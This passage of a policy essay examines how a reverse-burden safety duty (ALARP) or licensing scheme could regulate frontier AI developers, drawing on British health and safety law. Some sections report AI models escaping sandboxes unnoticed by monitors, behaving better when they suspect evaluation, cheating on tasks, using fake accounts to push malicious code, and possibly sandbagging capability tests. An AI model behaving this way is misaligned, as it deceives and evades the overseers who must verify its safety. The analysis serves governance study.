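Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. A six-month review would halve that chance but cost the developer and its users £2 billion. It would save 50 expected lives, worth £100 million at £2 million each. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending only £1 billion, half the cost of the review. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £10 billion and the review would be justified. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. But they suggest that a law requiring permission for every model could fail the cost test it applies to developers, while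 one confined to the most dangerous models could pass.

Developers could also shorten the wait by contacting the regulator early. Offshore operators send the regulator a design notification while they can still change the design. The regulator comments on anything that might later prevent it from accepting the safety case, but does not have to approve the design. An AI developer could do the same before training, when it is still easy to remove dangerous material from the data.

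### Expertise and capture

Requiring permission in advance demands more of a regulator than prosecuting afterwards. A prosecutor can choose a few strong cases and hire experts for them, while a licensing body has to assess every application on time. Wilkinson considers a competent regulator essential, because operators prepare their safety cases rigorously only if they expect someone to challenge them. A weak AI regulator might accept whatever developers sent it, giving the public false confidence, or refuse everything it did not understand.

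Reviews are more manageable because there are few frontier developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that reviews will be quicker and more thorough if few systems need them. ARI thinks the government must provide the first independent checks itself, because there is no private market for them yet, but could gradually hand the work over to assessors it approves.

Having few developers also increases the danger of capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The same officials would deal with the same handful of companies year after year and depend on them for information. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that reviewing a safety case requires judgement, which leaves room for undue favours. It adds that companies may find it easier to lobby over rules than over individual reviews, so detailed rules would not remove the problem.

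Before Piper Alpha, the Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and safety in the North Sea, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, as Energy Voice reports. Cullen recommended moving responsibility for safety to HSE, and the government did so. An AI safety regulator inside a ministry that promotes the AI industry would have the same conflict.

A regulator that has given permission may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. Wilkinson observes that the public may hold it partly responsible for any later accident. At a trial, the developer could point out that the regulator had accepted its precautions. HSE holds that acceptance does not mean an installation is safe, which limits that argument, and an AI law could state the same principle expressly.

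### Permission above a threshold

A legislature could require permission in advance only for models above a stated level of capability, and enforce the duty for the rest through inspection and prosecution. British law already divides chemical sites in a similar way, by how much dangerous material they hold.

There are also arrangements between full permission and none. They differ mainly in what happens while the regulator is undecided:

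| Arrangement | Example | While the regulator is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Full permission | Offshore production platforms | The operator must wait |
| Notice, with a power to object | Drilling an offshore well | The operator may start after 21 days |
| Inspection and prosecution | Most British workplaces | The business may carry on |
| Voluntary certification | Ball's proposal for frontier AI | The developer may carry on, but without the legal protection that certification brings |

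The notice system requires less of the regulator, which has to act only when it sees a problem, but if the regulator is overworked, dangerous projects go ahead by default. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed could work as a notice system if the government had the power to object before the wait ended. The audits in the FRONTIER Act are weaker than a notice system because a critical report would not in itself stop a release.

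*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from civil claims over customers' misuse of their models. This reverses the British combination, in which an operator needs permission and can still be prosecuted afterwards. Ball's scheme would avoid a single slow regulator, but it would lose some of the deterrent effect of liability and rely on the certifiers' judgement instead. ARI opposes any such protection and thinks complying with a federal scheme should not shield a developer from other claims.

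Ball also doubts that the law should regulate individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and thresholds based on computing power missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later stages of training. A threshold based on tested capability would deal with the missed models but not the frequent updates. Offshore operators need acceptance for a material change and must usually apply three months ahead, which would be unworkable for weekly updates.

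A safety case could instead cover a range of future changes. The illustrative case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. The developer would need a new safety case only when the model went beyond those limits. Ball prefers to regulate the company as a whole, including its security and its unreleased models. A regulator could combine the two approaches by licensing the company and requiring separate permission for each major increase in capability.

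A capability threshold would also give developers a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities, because the developer usually runs the tests first and would avoid the review if its model scored just below the threshold. The regulator would therefore need the power to test models below the threshold too, and enough staff to do so.

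## Could a developer meet the burden with the evidence available now?

In 2023, AI safety advocates proposed that developers prove their models safe beyond reasonable doubt. One critic replied that the rule would in effect ban AI development. Nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so no developer could supply one. The critic thought such a rule would make sense only if experts already knew that some kinds of model were safe and wanted developers to show that theirs was one of them.

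The critic did not expect a softer version to work either. A government office might demand thousands of pages that only large companies could afford to write, or it might accept proof of something narrow and largely unrelated to catastrophe, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

An ALARP duty partly answers this objection, because the developer only has to justify leaving precautions out. But that is hard when nobody can estimate a precaution's benefit.

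### When the benefit is unknown

Many safeguards for frontier AI fit that description. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to AI monitoring, states that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

Suppose a developer refuses to add a second monitoring system for its AI agents, which would cost £100 million a year. Rearranging the formula for the invented plant, the refusal is lawful only if the system would cut the yearly chance of an accident by less than

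C / (d × N × V)

With a disproportion factor of 10 and £2 million for each death prevented, the limit depends on how many people the accident would kill:

| Deaths in the accident | The developer may refuse if the system would cut the yearly chance by less than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |

The developer could easily justify refusing to reduce the risk further if the worst plausible accident would kill 10 people. If it would kill 1,000, the developer might be able to justify refusing with good records of past incidents. If it would kill a million, the developer would have almost no evidence to use, because no AI accident on that scale has happened.

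Under the "more likely than not" standard of proof, the developer could prove that the second monitor would probably achieve nothing and still have to add it. Suppose the monitor has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of cutting the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000. The expected cut is 1 in 100,000, which is twice the limit for an accident that kills a million people, so the formula still requires the monitor.

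A developer that bears the burden would therefore have to install nearly every safeguard that might plausibly prevent a catastrophe. That would be expensive, but it would not amount to a ban unless withholding the model also counted as a safeguard. In that case, a developer whose model is worth £10 billion a year to itself and its users could release it only by showing that release adds less than 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of a million deaths. Otherwise it would have to keep the model off the market, as the critic predicted.

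Nor can the developer fall back on recognised good practice, which frontier AI still lacks, as Feakins and colleagues observe.

### What the developer would have to show

An ALARP demonstration records why the developer stopped where it did. For a frontier model, it would have to contain:

- the hazards the developer considered, and how it looked for unfamiliar ones
- the safeguards known at the time, including those that rivals used or researchers had published
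- the safeguards it adopted, with evidence that they work
- the safeguards it rejected
- for each rejection, the cost (including delay and lost usefulness), the expected reduction in risk, and why the cost was grossly disproportionate

The last item is the hardest. Di Francesco and colleagues show how to calculate something similar for a much narrower system, the model that checks X-ray images of welds. It classifies each weld as sound, cracked, porous or lacking penetration, meaning that the weld metal does not reach all the way through the joint. They compare having an inspector check every image for £350, using the model alone, and having the inspector check only the images that the model flags for the two more dangerous defects.

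In a test on 246 images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. It correctly identified all 60 welds that lacked penetration, but the calculation still assigns a 1 in 64 chance that it will pass such a weld as sound. This is because the calculation starts by assuming that the model is equally likely to give any of its four answers, then updates that assumption with the test results. The resulting failure would cost about £97,500 on average, so the expected loss is about £1,500 for each weld with this defect.

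The cheapest method depends on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, sharing the work between the model and the inspector costs least once about 84.5% of the welds are sound. Below that, the inspector should check everything. (This assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which Di Francesco and colleagues admit is unrealistic.)

They also calculate when to stop testing. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, even perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth only £5,107, so a test costing more than that would not be worth buying. They treat the risk as ALARP at that point, but an ALARP duty with a disproportion factor would require more spending.

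Frontier models meet few of the conditions that make this calculation possible. The classifier performs one task with four possible answers. Engineers know the right answer for every test image and can estimate what a failed weld would cost. A frontier model has too many uses to list, and the failures that matter most have never occurred.

The amount of testing required is also a problem. If each test of a frontier model ends in either harm or no harm, and the calculation starts by treating the two as equally likely, then after 1,000 harmless tests the estimated chance of harm is about 1 in 1,000 per use. Reducing the estimate to 1 in a million would take about a million harmless tests, all of them realistic. The model would also have to behave the same way in tests as in use. This concern doesn't arise with the welds a classifier inspects, because testing the classifier doesn't change how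 they look.

### What developers now produce

OpenAI has described the most ambitious documents so far. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

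*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The safety case covers how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Any of the senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is valid.

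By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. It trained frontier models without live internet access, and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These documents deal mostly with hazards and the safeguards OpenAI has adopted. The dissent report comes closest to describing the safeguards OpenAI left out. A court applying an ALARP duty would also want to know what each missing safeguard would have cost and achieved. OpenAI's general standard, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, is looser. It promises not to deploy highly capable models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized", which OpenAI's leaders decide, and that phrase doesn't specify how much expense would justify stopping further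 risk reduction. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing how much danger its models pose. The independent evaluator METR reviewed part of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the company's document can check its reasoning, but not whether it omits an unfavorable test result. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to differ.

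*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it presented the alignment risk as a change from its previous assessment. This saves work when models appear every few months, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over into the new one.

Most companies promise less than these two. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

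An ALARP demonstration depends on several of the areas where companies were weakest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. For loss of control over AI systems, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. Some measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

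The scores measure what companies promised in writing by late 2025, which may be more or less than they do. They also predate OpenAI's safety cases. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practices found across the group would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator could use those practices as a starting point for judging what is practicable.

### Why good test results prove less than they used to

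A developer would rely mainly on tests to show that its safeguards work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning, which a monitor can read. But models can now solve harder problems without writing down their steps, and a monitor cannot check those steps. According to ifeng Tech's report on the findings (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

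AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a developer could not rely on results from an earlier model to show that the same monitor was good enough for a newer one.

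The tests are also becoming less reliable as evidence. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The developer therefore cannot assume that the model would behave the same elsewhere, although the result does not show that it would behave worse.

In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audits linked a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 to its awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company published little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

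A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

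A gap of that size could reverse an ALARP decision, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes further safeguards look less valuable than they are. Suppose the developer that refused the second monitor had found misbehaviour in 7% of test runs and calculated that the law required it to spend up to £50 million on the monitor. If the monitor cost £100 million, the refusal would look justified. But if the true rate in use was 34%, and the monitor's value rises in proportion, the limit would be about £240 million and the refusal would be a breach.

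Models' awareness of being tested also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard has worked. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but this would count in Anthropic's favour only if the reason was better training rather than greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which it was.

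Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to have thought nothing was real. This means tests can be more useful to a prosecutor trying to prove that a model is dangerous than to a developer trying to prove that it has done enough to reduce risk.

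### Is the burden unfair, or should the developer wait?

One could conclude from these gaps that the burden is unfair. A careful developer might run every known test, adopt every proven safeguard and still be convicted because the science is immature. The court in *Davies* assumed that the defendant knew the relevant facts, but here nobody knows them. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

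The opposite conclusion is that a company should not build its next model until it can tell how dangerous the model will be. Stelling and colleagues think frameworks should commit developers to pause if they cannot achieve the controls they need. OpenAI's view that documentation should come before further training also supports waiting. Missing evidence is a better reason to make a developer wait than to convict it, because requiring a company to wait does not imply that it did anything wrong.

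Developers can wait for short periods. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. But in both cases OpenAI had a specific weakness to fix, and it could cut off the internet and then test whether the barrier held.

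If a known test could settle whether a safeguard is worth its cost, running that test is itself a reasonably practicable precaution, and a developer that skipped it could hardly complain about the burden. But no known test can show that a model that behaves well under evaluation will keep doing so afterwards. If a catastrophe depends on that question, a developer might have to wait for years, and the critic of 2023 would be right to call the rule a ban. A legislature might still want a ban, but it should then vote for one openly instead of leaving a jury to impose it after the developer has released its model.

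## What would the drafters of such a duty have to decide?

A drafter could fit an ALARP duty with a reverse burden into five short subsections, but nearly every phrase involves a choice. The clause below, invented for illustration, borrows from sections 3, 37 and 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* and adds wording on cost and on prohibited models.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> (1) A frontier AI developer shall ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way it trains, uses and releases its models does not expose any person to a risk of catastrophic harm.
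>
> (2) A measure is reasonably practicable unless its drawbacks, including expense, delay and lost usefulness, would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.
>
> (3) A developer shall not train, use or release a model of a kind that regulations prohibit, whatever precautions it has taken.
>
> (4) In a trial for breach of subsection (1), the developer must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.
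>
> (5) Breach of subsection (1) or (3) is an offence punishable by a fine. A director who consented to the offence, or whose neglect led to it, is also guilty.

### Who owes the duty, and to whom

The drafters would have to define "frontier AI developer" so that a company can tell whether it is one before it starts work. The definition could depend on what a company's models can do, how much computing power it used to train them, or how much it spends.

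Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to define covered developers by their spending. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that computing power is hard to count because drafters would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the production of synthetic training data. It can also be a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's computing threshold. A definition based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

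Under a spending test, a company could tell from its accounts whether the duty applied to it, and start-ups would avoid the paperwork. But a small firm that strips the safeguards from a published model would owe no duty. The drafters could let ministers add such firms by regulation. British law does something similar for self-employed people, who owe the section 3 duty only if regulations describe their kind of business. The regulations can describe the business by its activity or by whether it may put other people at risk.

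The specimen protects "any person", which combines the British duties to employees and to the public. It leaves open whether people abroad count, which could greatly change a safeguard's calculated benefit. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of a pandemic that threatens everyone equally. If the developer had to count only the UK's 70 million or so people, the calculated benefit would be less than 1% of what it would be if the developer counted all 8 billion people in the world.

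### Training, internal use and release

A duty that began at release would be simpler to enforce, but it would not cover the theft of an unreleased model or harm the developer caused by using the model internally before release. Section 3 of the British Act avoids this gap by covering the way an employer conducts its "undertaking", meaning its business as a whole.

The EU AI Act's wording is less clear. Article 55, in the Act's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer might argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it keeps for its own research.

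A duty attached to each model could fail to cover serious danger that comes from using two models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that has a very capable AI agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. The specimen clause would require the company to consider the combination, because the duty concerns how the company uses its models.

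The wider duty would require the developer to justify its precautions before training starts, when removing dangerous data is still fairly cheap. It would also let an inspector question thousands of small experiments. Drafters could exempt experiments below a stated size, as long as the exemption did not cover models with access to the company's own critical systems.

### Which harms count

The British Act protects "health or safety" and sets no minimum number of victims. If an AI law used the same words, it would cover every piece of bad medical advice from a chatbot, but not a cyberattack that destroyed billions of pounds' worth of data without hurting anyone.

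SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act set minimum thresholds for casualties and damage instead. These keep the duty focused on disasters, but they can exclude large harms spread across many small incidents. If a model helped 1,000 poisoners kill one person each, no single incident would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 casualties.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is the broadest, extending to fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". Such a broad definition suits a general duty to assess and mitigate risk better than it suits ALARP. A developer can compare the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent, but there is no accepted value for damage to a fundamental right.

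The specimen also makes it an offence to expose people to a risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. British courts impose heavy fines on this basis. According to the law firm Beale & Co, National Grid Gas was fined £4 million in 2021 under section 3 because it had not handed over the records of 769 buildings when it sold part of its business, so routine inspections and maintenance could not take place. The company pleaded guilty, although no harm had occurred. An AI developer could similarly be guilty if it lost track of who was running copies of a dangerous model.

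### How much cost excuses a developer

Britain leaves the meaning of "reasonably practicable" to its courts, while Australia lists the relevant factors in the statute. If a British drafter left the phrase undefined, courts would apply *Edwards* and the later cases, and it would remain open to argument whether disproportion must be "gross". Subsection (2) settles that argument by including the word.

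The definition also needs to deal with burdens that rarely arise in a factory. The specimen includes delay and lost usefulness, so a developer could argue that a filter blocked too much legitimate biology research. Without those words, a court might consider only what the filter cost to build and run. The specimen leaves open whether withholding a model altogether counts as a "measure". A real statute should settle this, because the answer could decide whether the duty amounts to a ban.

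Parliament could go further and fix the disproportion factor. That would give developers a number to plan with, but less certainty than it seems. Suppose two experts disagree about a safeguard against an accident that would kill a million people. One thinks it would cut the yearly chance by 1 in 1 million, the other by 1 in 10,000. With each death prevented valued at £2 million, the most the developer would have to spend is:

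| Disproportion factor | If the cut is 1 in 1 million | If the cut is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £6 million | £600 million |
| 10 | £20 million | £2 billion |

The choice of expert changes the limit a hundredfold, compared with about threefold for the choice of factor. Drafters would do better to put "grossly" in the statute and leave any number to guidance, which the regulator can revise as the estimates improve.

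### Risks forbidden at any cost

Subsection (3) is an absolute prohibition. HSE explains that when a statute uses "shall not" without qualification, the accused cannot argue that complying was difficult or even impossible. Because such a rule is not limited to what is "reasonably practicable", section 40 would not apply to it, and the prosecution would have to prove the whole offence beyond reasonable doubt.

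The drafters would have to decide how to word the prohibition. A ban on models with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would copy HSE's upper limit on risk, but no prosecutor could prove such a figure to a jury. A ban on publishing the weights of any model that passes a specified test of help with making pathogens would be much easier to enforce. Developers would know which weights they could not publish, though they might train their models to score poorly on the test deliberately.

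British ministers might be able to impose such a ban without a new Act. Section 15 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets them make regulations to protect the public from risks arising from the activities of people at work, who include AI researchers. The regulations can require a regulator's approval, create offences and specify defences. A court might still doubt that Parliament meant a workplace safety law to govern chatbots that people use at home.

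### The wording of the burden

HSE advises that courts look primarily at a statute's wording to decide who has to prove a fact. If the drafter left out subsection (4), the burden of proof would probably stay with the prosecution, as it does in Australia.

The words "to do more than it did" follow section 40 of the 1974 Act and would require the developer to justify leaving out each safeguard it did not use. The drafter could instead write "to take the measure named in the charge", which would adopt the Australian High Court's approach in *Kirk*. The developer would then need evidence about one safeguard instead of dozens. The narrower wording seems fairer for frontier AI, where the benefit of many safeguards is unknown, and would probably be easier to defend against a human-rights challenge.

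The drafter should also state the standard of proof, which section 40 leaves to the courts.

### Fines, civil penalties and directors

A civil penalty would avoid most of the dispute over the presumption of innocence. The EU has chosen this route for general-purpose models. The AI Office can also, among other things, demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An order to change or withdraw a popular model could cost its developer more than any fine.

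A criminal conviction carries more stigma, but the size of the fine still matters. National Grid Gas's £4 million fine would be a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be £600 million for a developer with a turnover of £20 billion.

Subsection (5) is based on section 37 of the 1974 Act, which applies to any "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer" and to anyone who purports to act as one. The prosecution has to prove the person's consent, connivance or neglect. In an AI company, this might include a head of safety who could have vetoed a training run and did not. The threat of prosecution could make such people more careful, or make them reluctant to hold a veto. A drafter worried about that reluctance could limit liability to executives who overruled written safety advice.

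The specimen allows only fines, partly because the Court of Appeal relied on the absence of a prison sentence when it upheld the reverse burden in *Davies*. A legislature that wanted to imprison executives could create a separate offence of knowingly releasing a prohibited model and leave the whole burden of proof with the prosecution.

### How a code of practice could help

The specimen clause does not specify which tests a developer should run or which filters it should install. British law fills gaps like this with approved codes of practice. Under section 16 of the 1974 Act, HSE can approve all or part of a code, whether written by HSE or somebody else, but must first consult other public bodies and get the Secretary of State's consent.

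Under section 17, breaking the code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecution proves that the accused did not follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the matter that provision concerns as proved, unless it is satisfied that the accused met the legal requirement in some other way.

Suppose a code called for outside experts to spend 200 hours trying to evade a model's biological weapons filter before release. A developer skips the exercise and is charged under subsection (1). The prosecution would normally have to prove that the release exposed people to a real risk, which could mean days of conflicting expert evidence. If the court thought the code's provision relevant to that question, proof that the developer had skipped the exercise would be enough to establish the risk, unless the developer could show that it had protected the public equally well by other means.

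Section 17 therefore helps the prosecution with matters that it has to prove, whereas section 40 concerns only whether more was reasonably practicable. A legislature that was unwilling to reverse the burden of proof in general could use a code to get part of the same effect, limited to safeguards that the regulator had examined in advance.

The EU's code of practice works in a similar way. Companies may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Article 55 gives a "presumption of conformity" to companies that follow such a standard, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the presumption as a strong incentive to sign the code.

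HSE could approve an AI code under the existing Act, because section 16 allows codes on the general duties, including the duty in section 3. The code would be most useful to employers that use AI. It would matter to developers only if a court accepted that section 3 covers the release of a model.

### When the code goes out of date

Suppose a code approved in 2026 told developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, and models then learned to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A developer that kept the old monitor would still be following the code. Section 17 would not give it immunity, but a jury might hesitate to convict a company that had done what the regulator advised. If the developer instead replaced the monitor with something better, it would be departing from the code and have to satisfy the court that its new method met the requirement.

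An outdated code could therefore protect a developer with a weaker safeguard while creating more work for one with a better safeguard. Section 16 lets HSE revise or withdraw a code at any time, but either step needs the same consultation and ministerial consent as the original approval, and codes have no expiry date.

An AI law could make each code lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it, and let the regulator immediately suspend any provision that stopped working. It could also state that following the code does not excuse a developer that knew a safeguard had failed. Schuett and colleagues point out that requirements can differ in how specific they are. A code could set exact rules for securing model weights, where good practice is more settled, and only general aims for detecting deception.

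### Self-incrimination and trade secrets

A developer that bears the burden of proof has to collect evidence about its own decisions, and the regulator can use that evidence against it. HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers* explains that inspectors can require anyone with relevant information to answer questions, but the answers cannot be used as evidence against that person or their spouse or civil partner. Inspectors can also demand any document they need for an investigation.

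Tasmania protects individuals more widely. Under section 172 of its version of the Australian model Act (AustLII, *Work Health and Safety Act 2012*, 2012), nobody may refuse to answer a question or hand over a document on the ground of self-incrimination, but an individual's answers and documents can't be used against them except in a case about whether they were false. Neither law gives companies the same protection. An AI law could adopt Tasmania's rule, so that an engineer could explain a bad decision without the explanation being used to prosecute them.

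The drafters would also have to decide how to protect trade secrets in court. Section 28 of the 1974 Act generally forbids inspectors to disclose what they learn, including trade secrets, but makes an exception for legal proceedings. A developer might therefore have to choose between explaining its best safeguard in open court and losing the case. The drafters could let judges hear such evidence in private, which would also keep dangerous technical details from the public.

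Secrecy also makes it harder to write a code. The regulator may find a safeguard at one company and want the others to adopt it. Section 28 permits some disclosure that does not identify the source, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so rivals could easily guess which company it came from. A drafter could let the regulator require the result the safeguard achieves without publishing how it works.

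### The record of rejected safeguards

A written list of rejected safeguards would be the best evidence that a developer had considered the options, but it could also help a prosecutor build a case against the developer. Some companies would be tempted not to write one, or to have their lawyers write it and claim legal privilege, the right to withhold certain documents from an investigation.

HSE's guidance limits that tactic. A report is privileged if it was written mainly for use in expected litigation, but inspectors can demand one written to prevent further incidents. Confidential legal advice is also privileged, so a company could still move its frankest discussions into correspondence with its lawyers.

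The simplest remedy is to make the record compulsory. Before training or release, the developer would have to note each safeguard it seriously considered, its expected cost and benefit, and who rejected it. Failing to keep the record would be a separate offence that is easy to prove. To encourage candour, the law could also reduce the fine for a developer whose record showed an honest mistake. It should not bar the record from evidence, because the regulator would then lose the most useful information the duty produces.

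### Developers based abroad

Most frontier developers are outside Britain. According to HSE's *Prosecution of foreign defendants*, a foreign company with a branch or place of business in the UK can generally be prosecuted. If a company has neither, a British court can send it a summons, but this creates no obligation under UK law. If the company ignores the summons, the court can rarely try it in its absence.

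Extradition applies only to individuals, and only for offences punishable by a year or more in prison. According to HSE's guidance, most common health and safety offences do not qualify, which is hard to reconcile with the two-year maximum that Parliament introduced in 2008. An offence under the specimen clause would not qualify, because the clause allows only fines.

HSE would also struggle to gather evidence, because a developer in California would hold nearly all the relevant documents there. For evidence held abroad, HSE needs a court to send a formal request to the foreign authorities, and it cannot compel a witness overseas to attend.

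The usual remedy is to set conditions for access to the market. The law could require any developer that offers a frontier model in Britain to appoint a representative there, keep its safety records available to the regulator and deposit money to cover fines. A developer that refused could not lawfully sell its model to British customers. These conditions would give the regulator leverage over commercial services, but almost none over a foreign developer that published its weights for anyone to download.

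### Two packages

These choices depend on one another, and two combinations fit together reasonably well. One is the specimen clause, a criminal duty with a reverse burden. The other would replace subsection (4) with a licence:

> (4) A developer shall not train or release a model above the stated level of capability without a licence. The regulator shall grant one only if the applicant satisfies it, on the balance of probabilities, that the applicant will comply with subsections (1) and (3).

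This wording is also invented.

| | Criminal duty with a reverse burden | Licensing duty with an applicant's burden |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All those above a spending threshold | Those with a model above a capability threshold |
| When the developer makes its case | At a trial, after the alleged breach | Before training or release |
| What the government must prove first | That people were exposed to a real risk | Nothing, if the model is clearly above the threshold |
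| If nobody knows whether a safeguard works | The developer may proceed, but could be convicted later | The developer may have to wait |
| Use of a code | Departing from it counts against the accused | It shows applicants what evidence to submit |
| Foreign developers | Hard to try unless they have a British branch | Cannot lawfully offer the model in Britain without a licence |
| What the regulator needs | Investigators and a few strong cases | Enough specialists to decide every application on time |

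A developer might not know whether a second monitoring system would make its AI agents safer. Under the criminal package, it could release the agents and hope that the question never reached a court. If it did, and the prosecution proved a real risk, the developer would probably be convicted because it could not show that the monitor's cost outweighed its benefit. Under the licensing package, the regulator could refuse permission until the developer had tested the monitor, or grant a licence on condition that the developer installed it. Nobody would be convicted merely because the evidence was missing, but the public would have to wait for a model that might already have been safe.

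The criminal package costs less to run and suits safeguards whose value is fairly well known, such as securing model weights. The licensing package suits the few models whose release could cause irreversible harm, if the regulator has the staff to review them. A legislature could enact both, as Britain has for offshore platforms. The legislature would then have to decide whether a developer on trial could use its licence as evidence that it had done enough.
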